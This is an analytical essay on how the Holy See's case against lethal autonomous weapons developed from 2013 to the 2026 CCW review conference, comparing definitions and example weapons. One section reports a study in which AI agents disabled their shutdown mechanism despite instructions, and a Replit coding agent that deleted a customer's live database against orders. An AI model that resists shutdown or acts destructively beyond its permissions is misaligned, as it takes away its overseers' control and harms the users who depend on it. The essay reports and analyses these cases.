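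The sea around the ship isn't perfectly known either, so on a strict reading the Phalanx gun fails the test. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy chaff from the battleship *Missouri*, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*.

The Holy See wrote only that an armed robot is likely to pose "serious problems" if it lacks supervision or works in an open environment. It is unclear whether it would ban every weapon that meets either condition. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, which it defines as operating without supervision, so a gun may fall outside the ban while its crew is watching. Neither paper exempts missile defence. Mauri leaves weapons aimed at objects out of his analysis because he takes the Holy See's main concern to be the killing of people.

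An anti-radar loitering munition is a clearer case. It circles an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. If it has no radio link, nobody can switch it off after launch. Its possible behaviours are few and known, but the operator can't know who will be standing near the radar, or whether the enemy has parked it beside a hospital. The munition fails on supervision and environment, and it is autonomous under the 2016 paper's definition.

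According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s. It had arguably met the Holy See's definition of LAWS for more than twenty years when the diplomats urged states in 2016 to act before such weapons became a reality.

A drone that retrains itself in the field doesn't meet the Holy See's requirement of predictability, even if it has an off switch and patrols a small, well-mapped area. The Holy See wrote that the behaviour of a reprogrammable machine is unpredictable by definition. This conclusion is hasty, because a fixed control on the trigger could block any shot from outside the patrol area, whatever the drone had learned. Its operators wouldn't know which objects it might learn to attack, but they would know that it couldn't fire from outside that area. Whether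 they know "all possible behaviours" then depends on how much detail they use to describe those behaviours.

Knowledge of the environment is the hardest condition to meet. An example in Just Security is a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A closed perimeter in a demilitarised zone, one of Arkin's examples, might nearly meet the condition, but a city never would. A commander who knew every person, object and likely event in an area would have little need for a machine to find targets there.

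The diplomats also required all three conditions at once, so close supervision can't make up for imperfect knowledge. Applied strictly, the test would prohibit almost all armed robots with any autonomy. A rule that required closer supervision the less certain the surroundings were would be more useful to an army that accepted the Holy See's general aim.

### Agents that exceed their tasks

The first condition also depends on the off switch working. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, tested this with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They gave the agents simple problems and set up a shutdown that would interrupt the work. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it. In some cases, a model disabled it in up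 to 97% of runs. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes.

These agents exceeded the limits people had set for them, as the diplomats feared armed machines would, though nobody had designed them to. But the agents had access to the shutdown mechanism and the database, and a weapon's designer can wire the off switch so that the software has no access to it. The two cases are good evidence against relying on instructions alone to restrain a weapon that runs on a similar model. They don't show how often such a weapon would misbehave, and they aren't relevant to a radar-hunting weapon with a fixed program.

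### Three definitions compared

States still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US Defense Department counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department kept its 2012 definition when it revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

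The 2015, 2016 and American definitions classify the three example weapons differently.

| Weapon | 2015: can it innovate? | 2016: does it target without supervision? | US, 2023: can it target without further intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun with a crew watching | No | No | Yes |
| Radar hunter without a radio link | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that retrains itself | Yes | Only if nobody supervises it | Only if it can fire without an operator's approval |

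The American definition covers the most existing weapons, but it doesn't lead to a ban. Instead, the Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2015 definition covers the fewest. The mission's staff returned to it in their 2017 editorial for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, which equated LAWS with innovative armed robots. That definition would exclude the radar-hunting weapon, although the general rule of 2015 might still cover it because nobody can recall the weapon after launch.

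All three definitions work poorly for weapons that can operate with or without human supervision. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. A treaty that banned the capability to attack unsupervised would prohibit these drones even if an operator approved every shot. If it banned only unsupervised use, a government could keep the same drones and, when war came, change a setting to let them attack without approval.

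## What changed from Tomasi's statements to Jurkovič's

The Holy See had made most of its case against autonomous weapons before Jurkovič succeeded Tomasi. Its diplomats added the philosophical arguments in 2015, under Tomasi. In 2016 they wrote more about war and peace and less about why research should stop.

### Tomasi's speeches

Tomasi's first speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (2017), was mostly about armed drones. He called drones and autonomous weapons distinct, but said they had much the same humanitarian implications. He complained that governments withheld the data outsiders would need to check whether drone strikes were lawful. He also thought operators lacked the training and time to make ethical decisions, and cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots suffered from burnout. On autonomous weapons, he asked only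 for a mandate to "start thinking" about them.

By 13 May 2014, Tomasi had a position on whether well-programmed machines could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death: "The answer is no." He also rejected the excuse that someone else will develop these weapons if we don't. He argued that small states and armed groups probably couldn't invent them but could copy them once larger states had developed them. New weapons "from crossbows to drones", he said, had given their inventors only a temporary advantage. Mauri recalls that a church council temporarily banned the crossbow in 1139, when the weapon allowed peasants with little training to shoot down knights.

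Tomasi didn't restate this position in his *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* of 13 November 2014. He asked governments to renew the mandate and keep an official record of the debates. He also reminded them that a mandate on future weapons did not excuse them from discussing the drones already in use.

Tomasi's speech of April 2015, which Vatican Radio published, condenses the 2015 paper. He split the paper's first landmark into two points, one on becoming slaves of our inventions and one on meeting the face of another person. He merged its two landmarks on power and fascination into one. He left out the paper's warnings about frightened civilians and about wars becoming easier to start.

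At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015, the Holy See spoke in the general debate but not in the next day's session on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's list of statements doesn't include the speaker's name, so it doesn't show whether Tomasi gave the speech. It also doesn't show whether the speech dealt with these weapons.

### Jurkovič's speeches

Much of Jurkovič's speech of 11 April 2016 repeats the last pages of the 2016 paper, often word for word. His main addition was the historical argument that states had usually regulated weapons only after grave human tragedies. He listed nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines as examples. He said nothing about prudence or empathy, although both are in the paper he was introducing.

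In December 2016 Jurkovič returned to Tomasi's language. In the text published by Vatican Radio (2016), he called the decision to kill "a heavy responsibility for a human being", for which the human person is "uniquely suited". Tomasi had used both phrases in 2013. Jurkovič's sentence about taking humans "out of the loop" comes almost unchanged from Tomasi's speech of May 2014. The mission's staff presumably reused earlier texts, which is another reason not to attribute every difference to the ambassadors.

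The table leaves out November 2014, when Tomasi did not repeat his arguments. For April 2015 and April 2016, "both" means the paper and the speech.

| Argument | Nov 2013 | May 2014 | Apr 2015 | Apr 2016 | Dec 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines lack moral judgment | Yes | Yes | Both | Paper | Yes |
| Nobody may be accountable | Yes | Yes | Both | Both | Yes |
| War becomes less human | Yes | Yes | Both | Paper | Yes |
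| States should act early | Yes | Yes | Speech | Both | Yes |
| The face of the other (Levinas) | No | No | Both | Paper | No |
| Prudence | No | No | Both | Paper | No |
| Desire for power | No | No | Both | No | No |
| Gap between rich and poor states | No | No | Both | No | No |
| War becomes easier to start | Yes | Yes | Paper | Both | No |
| Weapons spread, or states race to build them | Yes | Yes | Both | Both | Yes |
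| Civilians live in fear | Yes | No | Paper | Paper | No |
| False security against terrorism | No | No | No | Both | No |

The first four arguments appear throughout the whole period. The argument about terrorism is the only one in the table that was new in 2016, and Jurkovič had dropped it by December.

The Holy See's papers discuss the desire for power only in 2015. The diplomats suspected that armies might want fully autonomous robots and technologically enhanced soldiers because of "dreams of power" rather than a need for defence. They held that people show their humanity by restraining their strength, for example when the strong make room for the weak. They also wanted anyone judging a research project to ask whether its purpose was legitimate security or a pure display of force, which would frighten rivals into imitating it.

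This advice is reasonable for a defence minister but hard to turn into a treaty, because an inspector could not tell whether a government had bought a robot out of fear or vanity. In 2016 the diplomats replaced this worry with a more ordinary one, that companies might push for these weapons for financial gain.

### Easier wars and new arms races

The Holy See argues that sending robots to fight may lead a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided. The government loses no soldiers, and the robots are fairly cheap, so its citizens have less reason to oppose the war. In 2014 Tomasi accepted that protecting one's own forces was legitimate, but he regarded the political consequences of casualties as "an important deterrent" to hasty military action.

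Tomasi first made this argument about drones, which have human pilots. It also applies to cruise missiles and, to a lesser degree, to body armour. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore remove only part of the problem. Reducing the risk to soldiers can also make it easier to use force for good purposes, such as defending a country under attack. The diplomats didn't consider how often force would be used this way.

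In their 2017 editorial for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Abi-Ghanem and Saldi rejected the idea that robots would fight only each other. They argued that armies look for an enemy's weak point, which is always human life, especially civilian life, and that a side that had lost its robots, or never had any, would attack people.

The 2015 paper also covers the periods before and after a war. In a tense period, a state might send small surveillance robots across a border, since no pilots would be at risk, and provoke a counter-attack. After a war, the victor might leave armed robots watching the defeated population, like a "sword of Damocles". The diplomats doubted that nations could build a durable peace under such surveillance.

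The Holy See made a more detailed argument about arms races in 2016. It wrote that computing advances so quickly that no balance between rivals would last, and each side would keep trying to exploit the latest innovation. It cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Because a country that stops alone may fall behind, this is a better argument for an agreement than for restraint by one state. But rivals would also need a way to check that the others had stopped, and neither paper proposes one.

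In 2015 the diplomats also feared that robotic weapons would widen the gap between rich and poor states, and that rich states could easily violate the airspace of weaker ones. Yet in the same paper they warned that armed robots might be cheap enough to spread uncontrollably, even to terrorists, who could arm civilian machines. Both could happen if rich states owned the best systems and everyone else owned simple ones. But cheap weapons can also help the weaker side, as Ukraine has shown by using large numbers of drones against a bigger invading army.

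### Fear among civilians

Tomasi said in 2013 that large populations lived in constant fear of drone strikes. The 2015 paper extends the point to autonomous weapons with two examples from the Second World War. The German Stuka dive bomber had a siren that terrorised civilians. The V1 flying bomb made a distinctive sound that people listened to anxiously because it meant a bomb was about to fall. The diplomats thought that machines constantly overhead and able to choose targets at any moment could be even more stressful.

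A weapon might therefore satisfy distinction and proportionality and still traumatise a whole city. This illustrates why the Holy See considers IHL insufficient, since lawyers assessing one attack at a time could miss the harm done by months of surveillance. But the evidence concerns aircraft and drones that people control. Someone on the ground usually can't tell whether a pilot or a program is choosing the targets, and the diplomats offered no evidence that the difference affects how frightened people are.

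In 2016 the Holy See added a quotation from Pope Paul VI, who told the United Nations in 1965 that terrible weapons cause "bad dreams" even before they cause victims.

### False security and terrorism

In its most ambitious claim of 2016, the Holy See argued that autonomous weapons would fail even on military grounds. It said that since the 1950s, advanced weapons had never resolved a conflict against determined groups who knew their own land, and that they had not stopped attackers who used crude methods and were ready to die. It concluded that autonomous weapons would bring "false security", and that the real fight against terrorism required justice, minority rights, political participation and development.

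The paper names no war and cites no study to support this history, which is also doubtful as an absolute claim. In 2009 the Sri Lankan army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that knew its territory well and had used suicide bombers for years. The army killed thousands of civilians in doing so, which makes the case a poor argument for military solutions, but it shows that force has sometimes ended such a conflict.

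A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, which is that weapons can't remove the grievances that lead people to join an armed group, and a government that relies on weapons alone may face the same conflict again. But this applies equally to fighter jets, tanks and spy satellites, which the Holy See did not ask the CCW to ban, and it doesn't show that a weapon becomes less useful when it selects its own targets.

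The diplomats wrote that autonomous weapons could provide no "lasting solution" to today's conflicts, but hardly any weapon could. Many armed forces also want these weapons for other purposes. A navy, for example, might buy an automatic gun to stop missiles rather than to end terrorism.

Mauri has a more basic criticism of the arguments about starting wars, which he considers the focus of Jurkovič's April speech. He thinks they are too general to settle whether a machine may use force against a specific target. Even if an autonomous weapon did not make war more likely, the Holy See would still have to explain why the weapon may not kill an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully shoot.

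He is right about that question, but diplomats writing a treaty must also decide whether the world would be safer without a whole class of weapons, and the risk of wars and arms races is relevant to that decision. A government could believe that it is sometimes permissible for a machine to kill a soldier and still support a ban because it feared an arms race.

### From banning research to urging caution

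The Holy See's requests did not become steadily stronger. The 2015 paper ends with the idea of prohibiting both the weapons and "the research that develops such systems", though the diplomats wrote only that they could "envisage asking" for this. In his speech that month, Tomasi called for prohibiting the weapons but not the research.

In its 2016 paper, the Holy See asked the CCW for a "courageous decision" to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but wrote only that states should be "cautious" about research and development. Near the beginning of his speech, Jurkovič sought to prohibit "the development and use" of these weapons, but near the end he repeated the paper's appeal for caution about their research and development. A ban on development would make that caution unnecessary, so the second passage was probably copied from the paper without revision.

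The difference between banning research and banning development matters because the same research can serve civilian and military robots. A programmer who teaches a delivery drone to recognise people may also help an army find targets. A ban on developing weapons would let that programmer continue, while a broad ban on research might not. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, the precedent Tomasi favoured, prohibits using or transferring those weapons but not research on them.

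The softer language of 2016 did not last. In their 2017 editorial, Abi-Ghanem and Saldi wrote that "we must certainly consider" prohibiting research and development of innovative armed robots.

### The Martens Clause

At the first meeting of the new Group of Governmental Experts, in November 2017, Jurkovič warned against giving robots legal personality. He said that a person is only "a datum, a set of numbers among others" to a machine. In 2018, the Holy See began to turn this moral objection into a legal one.

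In April 2018 the Holy See's delegation argued that an autonomous weapon might treat as acceptable behaviour that no rule outlaws but that is "forbidden by dictates of morality and public conscience". Mauri identifies this as the Holy See's first reference to the Martens Clause in its statements on autonomous weapons. In August the delegation cited the clause by name, called it a "crucial regulating compass", and pointed out that it is in the preamble of the CCW.

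The clause takes its name from the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, as a deliberately vague compromise over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be free to execute them, and smaller states wanted them treated as combatants.

Mauri argues that the Martens Clause rules out the inference that an army may do anything no treaty forbids. This would answer a government that saw no need for new law because no existing rule requires a human to make each decision to kill. But the clause doesn't specify who decides what humanity or public conscience requires. In 2024 the Holy See cited a conference in Vienna as a sign that public conscience about these weapons was "ever-growing". A conference attended largely by concerned governments and campaigners is weak evidence of what the public thinks. In December 2016 Jurkovič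 had lamented that the public conscience seemed to be growing less sensitive to the victims of war. If the clause's protection depends on that conscience, the protection could weaken too.

### The call for a moratorium

In 2021 the Holy See submitted a working paper to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference on translating ethical concerns into a "normative and operational framework". That year it also proposed an international organisation for AI, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

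By August 2024 the Holy See was asking for a moratorium during negotiations between governments. Its ambassador, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, made the request in Geneva, WFIN reported. In the same address he deplored the use of battlefields as "testing grounds" for ever more sophisticated weapons, according to the Catholic News Agency.

The Holy See's calls for a ban or moratorium became more frequent. On 22 May 2025 the Holy See (2025) strongly supported a legally binding ban by 2026. In September its foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, asked the UN Security Council for an immediate moratorium (Independent Catholic News, *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI*). The Holy See repeated the request in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*,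 2026).

Pope Leo XIV gave the campaign more weight. In his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, signed in May 2026, he called for an end to the technological arms race. On 30 October he urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete measures to ban lethal autonomous weapons (ABC Color, *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas*, 2026). He also said that people should, "when necessary, reject" applications of AI (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026).

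### The November 2026 conference

The Holy See submitted a paper, dated 19 November 2026, to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. It wrote that decisions about life and death "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). It argued that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgment also involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. It added that AI makes war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data", much as Jurkovič had warned in 2017.

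Jurkovič makes largely the same argument as Tomasi did from 2013 to 2015, but the request is different. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the Holy See's call for a moratorium on "the development and use of LAWS". The Holy See also wanted a specific prohibition on those that target human beings or "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana reports that a binding treaty would regulate the rest.

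Regulating some autonomous weapons means allowing them to exist, which neither earlier paper clearly did. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles could be legal under such a treaty if its designers had good reason to expect no human casualties. A radar-hunting munition also targets an object, but a commander who launched it towards a city could probably expect it to kill someone. The new test therefore depends more on whom a weapon is likely to kill and less on whether it can change its own behaviour.

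The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without the treaty mandate the Holy See wanted. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The participants agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

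In December 2016 Jurkovič described setting up a group of experts as "the least that the CCW can do". Ten years later, governments have gone further and agreed to start developing international rules. Those rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).
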